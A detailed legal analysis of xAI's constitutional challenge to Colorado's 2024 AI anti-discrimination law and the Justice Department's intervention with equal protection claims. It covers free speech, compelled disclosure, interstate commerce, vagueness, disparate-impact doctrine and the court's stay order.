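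xAI's speech claim rests on a point that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF later made against the FTC: developers' judgments shape a language model. xAI finds such judgments at every stage, from the choice of training text to the system prompt. Grok's published instructions, for example, tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated.

The complaint illustrates this with a basketball example. Suppose a model links Nikola Jokić, the Denver Nuggets' star, to "basketball" with a strength of 0.6, and Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of Oklahoma City with a strength of 0.3. When asked for the best player, the model names Jokić. A developer from Oklahoma City could train it on selected data until Gilgeous-Alexander's link reached 0.9 and the answer changed. xAI calls the example simplified, and real models do not store an opinion in one number, but developers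 can train their preferences into a model.

xAI concludes from this that "[e]very choice that xAI makes when developing Grok is an expressive act". It compares itself to video game makers, whose games the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and to the social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

"Every choice" is too broad, since training a model to read invoices more reliably expresses very little. *Moody* is also narrower than xAI needs, because the majority dealt with feeds that applied the platforms' own content rules and did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that a platform's link to protected expression might weaken if the platform left content decisions to AI.

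Two lower courts have also been cautious, though their rulings don't bind courts in Colorado. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block that state's rules on personalized social media feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged on free speech grounds (Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

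xAI has a second argument that does not require Grok to have rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad, even though its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. xAI argues that its users are likewise entitled to Grok's unaltered answers. That is persuasive for someone asking about history. When a lender asks Grok about a loan applicant, though, the lender receives the answer and the applicant bears the consequences.

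### A rule about decisions or about messages

Even if Grok's output is speech, how strictly a court reviews the law depends on what the law regulates. xAI argues that the law regulated content, because a developer owed a duty of care when its system assessed job applications but not when the same system worked on protein folding. xAI also alleges that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because its diversity exemption permitted differential treatment that Colorado liked while the rest of the law discouraged the kind it disliked. Courts almost always strike down laws that discriminate by viewpoint.

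The counterargument is that the law applied because someone made a decision about a job or a loan, regardless of what opinions the software expressed. Antidiscrimination laws often restrict speech incidentally. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct even though it can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A low score that keeps someone from getting a job interview might likewise count as part of the hiring. If so, Colorado would probably have needed to show only that the law served a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened speech no more than necessary.

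The precedents on commercial information are divided. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court gave reduced protection to a credit report sent to a few subscribers because it concerned no public issue. Grok's summary of a loan file resembles that report. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using pharmacy records for marketing, treating them as restrictions on speech.

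xAI relies most on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), another case against Colorado. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides in that case had agreed that the websites would express the designer's own message. A lender that asks Grok to summarize a loan file is not looking for xAI's views on fairness.

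xAI is on firmer ground when it describes what compliance might do to Grok as a whole. Its chatbot and its business products run on the same general-purpose model. If xAI had to retrain that model for lenders in Denver, people asking about politics would get the retrained model too. One technique it cites is to add sentences to the training data, so that "she worked as an engineer" appears alongside "he worked as an engineer".

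No court has examined whether xAI would in fact have had to retrain anything. xAI alleges that every way of taking reasonable care requires changes to the training data, the model's internal design or its fine-tuning. Yet its own examples include rewriting the system prompt, which a developer can do for one product without changing the underlying model. xAI could also have used its business contracts to ban customers from using its AI for high-stakes decisions, as it already did for ordinary users, though it would have lost sales.

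### The compelled disclosures

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments can usually make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. This rule is an exception to the First Amendment's general protection against compelled speech.

xAI argues that the exception covers only misleading advertising, and that reports about bias are not advertising at all. It also argues that the disclosures are neither factual nor uncontroversial, because a developer has to describe its product using Colorado's definition of discrimination. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of fairness and disagree about which to use. xAI also cites *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a decision of the federal court in Colorado, for the rule that compelled statements about a product's risks get strict scrutiny. Since the same court would have heard xAI's case, this was a useful precedent.

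But the required disclosures varied a good deal. A summary of training data types for a business customer is close to ordinary product documentation. A public statement about how xAI manages the risk of algorithmic discrimination requires more judgment. A report to the attorney general that a product has probably caused discrimination is close to an admission of fault. A court could have upheld the documentation requirement and still blocked the requirement to report discrimination.

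xAI proposed that Colorado could test AI models itself and publish the results. That would show how Grok treats invented applicants, but not how a particular lender has set it up. xAI also argued that a mandate was unnecessary because AI companies already publish such research. It cited a test by Anthropic's engineers that found Claude 2.0 favoring women and nonwhite people in some simulated decisions. If companies publish this voluntarily, the state has less need to require it, but it is also harder to argue that publishing it means endorsing Colorado's politics.

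### Business outside Colorado

The 2024 law did not expressly require Colorado residents to be in the state when someone made a decision about them. In xAI's example, a Coloradan visits a clinic in another state. The clinic's owner has no office in Colorado, and xAI developed Grok in California. If the clinic used Grok in a medical decision about the visitor, xAI could have been liable under Colorado law.

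The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms anywhere that kept breeding pigs in cramped pens. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to rebuild their barns or give up the Californian market. The farmers argued that states may not control business practices elsewhere. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that do so, and the court ruled against the farmers.

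This undercuts xAI's complaint that it would have had to change Grok nationwide to satisfy one state. The farmers made much the same complaint about their barns. A developer in Denver would have had the same duties as xAI, so it also makes little difference that, as xAI points out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based outside Colorado too.

xAI relies instead on a footnote in *Ross*. The court distinguished an older case about an Illinois law on corporate takeovers, which "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". The last part of that phrase is a problem for xAI. Colorado's law covered only developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI told the court that it had many registered users there.

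The clinic example still has some force because the medical decision takes place in another state. In *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), a federal appeals court found that Minnesota had gone too far by regulating precious-metal traders' dealings with Minnesotans anywhere in the world. *Ross*, decided a year later, did not clearly reject that reasoning. A judge who agreed with xAI could have exempted decisions made outside Colorado and left the law in effect for a lender in Denver.

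Six justices in *Ross* preserved the *Pike* balancing test, though the pork producers lost under it. xAI's best precedent is *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), in which the federal appeals court that covers Colorado blocked a New Mexico law on online material harmful to minors, partly on the ground that the internet needs consistent rules. xAI argues that AI also needs consistent rules.

The complaint gives no figure for the cost of compliance, and much of its discussion of the burden consists of White House statements about American leadership in AI. xAI calls the law's benefit speculative because the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate, though Colorado could have offered evidence of discrimination in court.

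xAI also describes existing law in two ways. In its free speech argument, civil rights statutes target intentional discrimination "with precision", while Colorado's law goes much further. In its commerce argument, largely the same statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes", so Colorado's law adds little. If they do prohibit such outcomes, it is harder to portray a duty to avoid them as a new state ideology.

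### The disputed terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts tolerate more uncertainty in rules for businesses, which can take legal advice, and less in rules that restrict speech. xAI's vagueness claim is therefore stronger if the court accepts that the law restricts speech.

| Term | xAI's objection | What the statute provided |
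|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Unclear how it differs from existing legal tests, or whose perception counts for a "perceived" characteristic | A definition, a list of characteristics and exceptions, but not which law makes a difference "unlawful" |
| Diversity; historical discrimination | Unclear which groups count and how far back to look | No definition of either |
| Substantial factor | "Any use" of "any content" covers almost everything | The output had to assist a decision and be capable of changing it |
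| Reasonable care; reasonably foreseeable | Undefined | No definition, but a presumption of care for companies that met the detailed requirements |
| High-level summary; general statement | Unclear how much detail is enough | Subjects to cover, but no level of detail |
| Credible report; reasonably likely | Unclear whether one consumer's complaint is enough | A 90-day deadline, but no threshold |

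xAI's vagueness challenge is weakest against "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied in negligence cases for more than a century. "Substantial factor" is more open to attack, because the statute's broad "any use" wording fits awkwardly with the requirement that the output could change the decision. xAI argues that the law would cover a judge who used AI to list clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades in a spreadsheet. But the statute excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", an exception the complaint does not quote.

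xAI's questions about "historical discrimination" are harder to answer. It asks whether the term includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, and the statute gives no help. The phrase appears only in the diversity exemption, however, so the uncertainty mainly affects companies that want to use the exemption. xAI did not say that it did.

The law let the attorney general write rules, which could have filled some of these gaps. xAI regards that power as part of the problem and warns that he could use it against "his political opponents". Clear rules issued before enforcement began would have considerably weakened the vagueness claim.

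### The ruling in California

xAI had already sued California in December 2025, and in July 2026 it sued a third state, Minnesota, over a ban on "nudification" technology, as ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reported. The California case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns Assembly Bill 2013. This law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

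On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires California to show a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he doubted that *Zauderer* applied outside misleading advertising. xAI argues in its Colorado case that it does not.

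xAI had called it "far from clear" that the information had any value to consumers. Bernal thought it strained credulity that no consumer could learn anything useful from it. Even so, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, once there was evidence about how useful the summaries were. A preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility.

On vagueness, he noted that California followed the term "high-level summary" with a precise list of contents, and that xAI had easily used the word "dataset" in its own complaint despite calling it unclear. He also rejected the argument that the list was too vague because it was not exhaustive.

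xAI struggled partly because its arguments lacked specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had also argued that the California law took its trade secrets without compensation, a claim it did not make in Colorado. The judge did find that xAI had standing, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case by an advocacy group that supports California.

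xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's brief called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for broad speech rights, also took California's side. Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* explains its view that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

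The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The disclosure law remains in force, and the case before Bernal is on hold.

The Ninth Circuit may treat some disclosures differently from others. On November 9 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Colorado's disclosures also ranged from facts about a product to estimates of future risk.

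None of these rulings would bind a court in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit. Bernal's reasoning would have helped Colorado defend its requirements to summarize training data and explain how a system was tested. It also suggests that xAI would have needed evidence about real customers, since the traveling patient and the clerkship spreadsheet are hypotheticals too.

His ruling helps Colorado much less in defending the duty of care. xAI had argued that California was using disclosure to influence Grok's viewpoints, and had quoted a statement about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the words came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute showed a plan to regulate what models produce. A judge could not have given the same answer in Colorado, where the statute required developers to protect people from the discriminatory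 results of using their systems.

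## The Justice Department's equal protection claims

xAI attacked Colorado's duty of care mainly as a restriction on speech. The Justice Department argued that companies could carry out the duty only by discriminating themselves. Its complaint makes two claims, both under the Equal Protection Clause. Count one alleges that the 2024 Colorado law compelled discrimination. Count two alleges that the law's diversity exemption authorized it.

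### How the department entered the case

The department moved to intervene under 42 U.S.C. 2000h-2, a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It lets the United States join a lawsuit over a denial of equal protection based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The acting attorney general certified the case, and the department filed its motion fifteen days after xAI sued. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day in a short order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). He wrote that the statute gave the United States an unconditional right to intervene, so the order is not evidence of his view of the merits.

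The department could use this route only because xAI had made its own equal protection claim. A separate federal lawsuit would have been riskier. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the attorney general could not sue over violations of the Fourteenth Amendment without authority from Congress. That ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, but Weiser could have cited it.

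xAI's equal protection claim attacked only the diversity exemption. Once in the case, the department added the much broader count one. It might have had trouble winning broader relief, because xAI had asked for protection only for itself. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), an intervenor that wants more than the original plaintiff has to show its own standing.

The complaint cites the December 2025 order but makes no preemption or Commerce Clause claim. Cooper and colleagues note that it does not discuss the law's effects on other states. The Justice Department (2026) announced the intervention on behalf of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. Even so, the law firm Proskauer (2026) says the intervention appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump signed the order.

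### Compelled discrimination

The argument in count one has five steps:

1. The law makes developers and deployers answerable for disparate impact, even when nobody intended it.
2. To avoid liability, they have to watch how their systems' results differ by race, sex, religion and other characteristics.
3. Some difference always turns up, so they adjust the system until the difference shrinks.
4. Adjusting a system to change results by race or sex is itself discrimination by race or sex.
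5. Companies do this because Colorado's law pressures them to, so Colorado is responsible.

The department alleges that outputs "inevitably include disparities" and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This is a prediction about how companies would behave. The statute never told companies to consider anyone's race or sex when making a decision, and the department's wording, as quoted by Proskauer, is that the law "effectively requires" them to do so.

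Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered every race, so it protected white applicants too if a hiring tool disadvantaged them. They could lose that protection only through the diversity exemption.

In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights wrote that disparate-impact liability under federal law "cannot sensibly be applied to white males", and the law professors Richard Primus and John Donohue have drawn similar conclusions. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagrees and maintains that federal disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups alike. If Colorado's law also protected both, it would be harder to portray as a scheme to favor minorities. Count one would survive, though, because a company that used race to correct a disparity against white applicants would also be discriminating by race.

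### Liability for unequal numbers

The first step depends heavily on whether "unlawful" in Colorado's definition referred to existing discrimination law. If it did, the furniture chain could have kept any rule about employment gaps that employment law allowed.

On that reading, Colorado would have been telling companies to avoid results that federal employment law already forbids, so count one would also be a challenge to the federal rule. But if "unlawful" meant only what the 2024 law itself prohibited, the law had no express defense for a justified difference, and count one would be considerably stronger. Domenico could have asked the Colorado Supreme Court which reading was right, as federal judges sometimes do before striking down an ambiguous state law.

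The department argued in its complaint that, even on the narrow reading, companies had to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness" because the duty of care covered foreseeable risks. A cautious company might well have removed differences that a court would have allowed.

The "reasonable care" standard helps Colorado more, because unequal results alone did not violate it. A developer that tested its system, documented the risks and warned its customers could have won a case under the law even if the system still gave women lower scores.

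In *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had accused Texas's housing agency of giving too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to projects in white suburbs. The majority wrote that disparate-impact claims help to expose "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as disparate treatment.

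They also set limits. Liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", because companies might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. A plaintiff must therefore identify a policy that causes the disparity, and the defendant must have a chance to justify it. Courts that find a violation should focus on removing the offending practice, and should prefer race-neutral remedies if they order anything more.

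Colorado could have cited this decision to show that the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact liability with safeguards, and argued that reasonable care was also a safeguard. The department could have answered that the 2024 law did not spell out the safeguards the justices listed.

### From watching results to changing them

The second step of the argument is largely accurate. Colorado's impact assessments and yearly reviews would have led companies to compare results across groups. But comparing results across groups does not in itself mean treating anyone differently. Large American employers, for example, have reported the race and sex of their workers to the federal government for decades.

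Companies that find a difference can respond in several ways:

- The furniture chain could stop its program from considering gaps in employment. It would make the change because of women's results, but no applicant's score would depend on sex.
- The software company could retrain the program to reduce unequal results. It might use data on sex during training, although the finished program would never see whether an applicant was a man or a woman.
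- The chain could set a lower passing score for women. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this with employment tests, whether by sex, race, color, religion or national origin.

The department's fourth step is most convincing for separate passing scores, which Colorado did not require and federal law already prohibits. It is much weaker for the first response, in which a company drops a poor predictor of bookkeeping skill. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court explained that a government acts with a discriminatory purpose only if it chooses a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm. The company has a good reason to drop the predictor regardless of anyone's sex.

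The line between these cases is unsettled. The department's best support comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and candidates who had done well sued. The Court ruled for them under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. It held that an employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

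Colorado's duty applied earlier, once a company could reasonably foresee a risk. A deployer might therefore have had to address a disparity before it had enough evidence under *Ricci* to take race into account. It could have avoided the conflict by choosing a race-neutral correction. If none existed, one law might have required it to act while another prohibited the only action available, which is the conflict described in count one. How often this would happen is partly a technical question.

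But the *Ricci* majority also wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The law professor Pauline Kim relied on this distinction in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) to argue that New Haven went wrong by taking back results that particular people had relied on, and that a company that finds bias in a hiring algorithm can generally revise it for future applicants. Much of the work Colorado required of developers would have come before anyone applied for a job.

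Richard Primus offered a similar reading in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). He suggested that the justices may have been troubled by the "visible victims", the firefighters who had studied, passed and then lost their promotions. On that reading, disparate-impact law remains constitutional as long as companies' corrections do not single out identifiable people for harm. Primus also saw a possible broader reading, under which the whole doctrine conflicts with equal protection. Count one depends on something close to this broader reading.

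Justice Antonin Scalia came close to adopting this argument. He joined the majority in *Ricci* but wrote separately that disparate-impact laws "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they push employers to judge their policies by racial outcomes. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not require private employers to do so. He predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" but did not say how courts should resolve it. No other justice joined his opinion.

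Scalia considered the possible defense that courts could treat disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. He doubted that this would save Title VII, because employers have no defense under it for acting in good faith, and perhaps none even if their hiring standards were also entirely reasonable. Colorado's 2024 law partly provided such a defense through its reasonable-care standard, and in that respect it was arguably easier to defend against Scalia's objection than Title VII.

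### From a company's choice to a state command

Private companies would have adjusted the software, and the Equal Protection Clause does not bind them, so the department had to connect their choices to the state. Governments cannot order private businesses to discriminate by race, and the Supreme Court has sometimes found that governments may not encourage it either.

A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied a similar idea in *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998). The FCC had compared radio stations' workforces with the local population when deciding how closely to examine their hiring. It set no formal quota, but the court found that the comparison pressured stations to hire by race, applied strict scrutiny and struck down the hiring rules. The case is perhaps the closest precedent for count one, because the pressure was indirect there too.

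Colorado's law set no such numerical benchmark, let companies choose how to reduce the risk of discrimination, and gave them a defense that did not depend on equal results. A court might therefore have found the pressure much weaker than in the radio case. It could have reached the opposite conclusion if evidence had shown that companies or the attorney general treated equal numbers as the only safe result, but no such evidence exists because Colorado never enforced the law.

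Another obstacle to having the whole law struck down would have been *United States v. Salerno* (1987), under which a challenger generally has to show that a law is invalid in all its applications. If the furniture chain could meet its duty by dropping a useless question, the law would have had at least one valid application.

### The June 2026 opinion on Title VII

Six and a half weeks after the department joined xAI's case, it applied much the same reasoning to federal employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked on February 2 whether disparate-impact liability under that law was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Federal agencies normally follow such opinions, but courts do not have to.

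The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent". It repeats Scalia's argument that such liability puts a racial thumb on the scales. It also cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who argues that the doctrine makes nearly everything an employer does presumptively illegal, because almost any job requirement affects some protected group more than another.

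On the fourth step of count one, the opinion goes beyond *Ricci* by treating even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. One authority it cites is a 2024 dissent by Justice Samuel Alito, which has no legal force. Alito dissented when the Supreme Court refused to hear a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. The appeals court had upheld the school's race-neutral admissions policy, even though opponents argued that officials had adopted it to change the school's racial makeup.

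A newer precedent, *Louisiana v. Callais*, gives the department more support. The Supreme Court decided the case on April 29, 2026, five days after the department filed its complaint. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a judge found that its earlier map probably violated the Voting Rights Act. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais*, the justices held that complying with the act did not give the state a compelling interest in the new map. They also narrowed the act so that it imposes liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

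*Callais* weakens one defense of disparate-impact law, the argument that an employer may consider race because a statute requires it to. But the case concerned Louisiana's own sorting of voters by race, and the decision does not settle whether a state may require private companies to take reasonable care to avoid unequal results.

The department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that disparate-impact liability under Title VII can survive only if courts apply three limits. It presents these limits as consistent with *Inclusive Communities*, but they are harder on plaintiffs than the limits in that decision.

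| Issue | Supreme Court in 2015 | Office of Legal Counsel in 2026 | 2024 Colorado law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Defendant may keep a policy if it proves the policy necessary to achieve a valid interest | Practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose | No express defense, unless "unlawful" brings one in |
| Cause | Plaintiff must point to a policy that causes the disparity | Same, with proof that outside factors and other practices did not cause it | Difference must result from use of an AI system |
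| Alternatives | Plaintiff must show an available practice with less impact that serves the defendant's legitimate needs | Alternative must be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account | No express test |

The Supreme Court and the Office of Legal Counsel differ most on how a policy must be justified. In 2015 the justices required proof that a policy was "necessary to achieve a valid interest". The Office of Legal Counsel reads necessity so loosely that only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" could lead to liability. Under that reading, the furniture chain would probably win by offering a sensible reason for caring about employment gaps, even if it had never tested whether they predicted poor bookkeeping.

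The opinion's discussion of alternative practices relies partly on *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 5, 1989. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the ruling. The opinion acknowledges that Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on the burden of proof but does not address the significance of the June 4 date.

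The opinion threatened Colorado's law but also gave the state a possible defense. If a narrower reading can save a federal law, it might save a state law too, so Colorado could have asked a court to read "unlawful" as including the safeguards from *Inclusive Communities*. However, federal judges have less freedom to narrow state laws than federal ones, because state courts have the last word on what a state law means.

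In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel does not extend its conclusion to age discrimination, because distinctions by age do not receive heightened constitutional scrutiny. The same logic should apply to disability and veteran status, which were also on Colorado's list. So even if a court had accepted count one for race and sex, companies could still have had a duty to protect older applicants from a biased hiring tool.

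### Authorized discrimination

Count two concerns only the diversity exemption. According to Proskauer, the department alleges that the exemption "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment" and allows otherwise illegal algorithmic discrimination when a company aims to increase diversity.

The Justice Department's press release describes the clause as a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms" designed to advance diversity, but leaves out the statute's requirement that the system's sole purpose had to be expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. A company that uses AI to find promising engineers at historically Black colleges expands its pool, but if it then rejects white candidates because of their race, it has gone beyond that purpose.

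The Supreme Court has generally accepted the first kind of effort. In *Ricci*, the Court did not question an employer's "affirmative efforts to ensure that all groups have a fair opportunity to apply" for promotions. It repeated those words in *Inclusive Communities* and added that "mere awareness of race" does not invalidate race-neutral efforts to address segregation.

Outreach can still raise constitutional problems. After losing the Lutheran Church case, the FCC wrote new rules that focused on recruitment. The same appeals court struck these down in 2001, finding that they pressured broadcasters to direct their recruiting at women and minorities. Colorado's clause did not pressure companies in a comparable way, since they could ignore it without penalty.

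The exemption also could not have made anything legal under federal law, because no state can waive Title VII or other federal civil rights statutes. It only removed certain conduct from the 2024 law's own definition of algorithmic discrimination. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Title VII protects majority-group workers on the same terms as everyone else. A white applicant whom an employer rejected because of race could still have sued under federal law.

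This reply is persuasive but may be incomplete. The department could argue that Colorado offered residents an additional protection against discrimination, then withdrew it when the discrimination served diversity. People disadvantaged by such a system would have had less help from the state than other victims, which resembles a literal denial of "equal protection."

Colorado's other reply is that permitting a private decision differs from making it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has coerced or significantly encouraged it. An exemption looks more like a choice not to regulate. But the department could answer that the legislature endorsed increasing diversity and redressing historical discrimination when it named them as acceptable purposes.

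If a court had found that the clause authorized racial preferences, Colorado would have had great difficulty defending it. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found their diversity goals too vague for a court to measure and objected that the programs had no logical end point. Colorado's clause did not define diversity and had no end date.

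The phrase "redress historical discrimination" raises a problem that the Supreme Court addressed in *Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, had required the main contractors on its construction projects to subcontract at least 30 percent of the value of their contracts to minority-owned businesses. The Court struck down the program because the city had not shown the discrimination in its local construction industry that the program was supposed to remedy. Denver met this test in 2003, when the federal appeals court that covers Colorado upheld its contracting program after the city presented extensive evidence. Colorado's 2024 law came with no comparable findings, and its clause named no industry, period or group.

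These two precedents concern institutions that used race to distribute places or contracts. To apply them to Colorado, the department first had to show that the exemption did more than allow companies to invite more people to apply.

### How far the two claims would reach

The legislature or a judge could easily have resolved count two by removing the exemption and leaving the rest of the law intact. Similarly, in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court found that an exception to a ban on automated calls violated the First Amendment, so it removed the exception and kept the ban. Such a victory would have done little for xAI, which would still have owed the duty of care under a law that applied to slightly more conduct.

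Count one has no such simple fix, and its argument is not specific to AI. An employer that uses a paper exam can also change it after seeing the results, for fear of a lawsuit. If a court accepted that this pressure alone amounts to government-imposed discrimination, the same reasoning would threaten disparate-impact rules in employment and housing across the country. It would also give the administration a way to challenge state disparate-impact laws, which the April 2025 order had directed the attorney general to examine.

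A law professor who supports that outcome expects the issue to reach the courts soon. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims. Such a company would probably cite the federal rule in its defense, and a judge might then have to decide whether the rule is constitutional.

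Until a court does so, employers face conflicting legal pressures. The June opinion did not repeal anything, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law. Some states have recently strengthened those claims. Yet the federal government now regards some corrections for unequal results as unlawful discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias.

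## The court docket and Colorado's repeal

No judge has ruled on these equal protection arguments in the Colorado case. By mid-November 2026, seven months after xAI sued, the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had 25 numbered entries, most about scheduling, paperwork or lawyers joining the case. Two orders had real consequences, and nobody opposed either one. The first let the United States join the case on April 24, and the second granted a stay on April 27.

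### Two uncontested orders

The clerk first assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung. Magistrate judges assist the district judges and can take over a whole civil case only if every party consents. Not every party did, so on April 14 the case was randomly reassigned to Chief Judge Domenico, who referred pretrial matters to Chung. This division of labor is relevant to the stay because, under the federal statute on magistrate judges, Chung could have recommended how to rule on a contested injunction but could not have issued one.

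On April 24, the day Domenico let the United States join the case, xAI and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case and approve their agreement on enforcement. The Justice Department then filed a revised request that included the United States, and Chung granted it on April 27.

Chung gave his reasons in one sentence of his *Minute Order* (2026). He applied the factors that the Colorado court normally uses for stays, which come from a 2006 case, *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows*: the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience, the interests of people outside the case, and the public interest. He found that a stay would not harm xAI, which had agreed to it, and would save everyone the cost of litigating.

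To get a preliminary injunction, xAI would have had to show that it was likely to win the case and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Chung considered neither question, and his order does not discuss free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness or equal protection.

He also wrote that the stay "does not negatively impact nonparties", which is debatable, though nobody in the case had a reason to dispute it. Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so if he did not, nobody else could have enforced it for a Coloradan whom a company had rejected without the required notice.

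### What the stay forbids

Chung's order has three working parts:

- Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must file that motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the final adoption of rules implementing the 2024 law or its replacement.
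- All other deadlines are on hold until the court decides the motion.

The order works as an amnesty, not just a delay, because it protects conduct according to the date it happened. Suppose Weiser adopts final rules on December 15, 2026, which makes xAI's motion due by January 12, 2027. If Domenico rules on April 1, the state can never pursue a violation that took place on or before April 15, even if xAI loses. The state could pursue a furniture chain for failing to notify job applicants on April 16, but not for the same failure in February.

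The amnesty covers every company because Chung did not limit the bar on enforcing the law to xAI, even though xAI's complaint had asked for protection only for itself. Other AI companies therefore got more from the agreement than an xAI victory would have given them directly.

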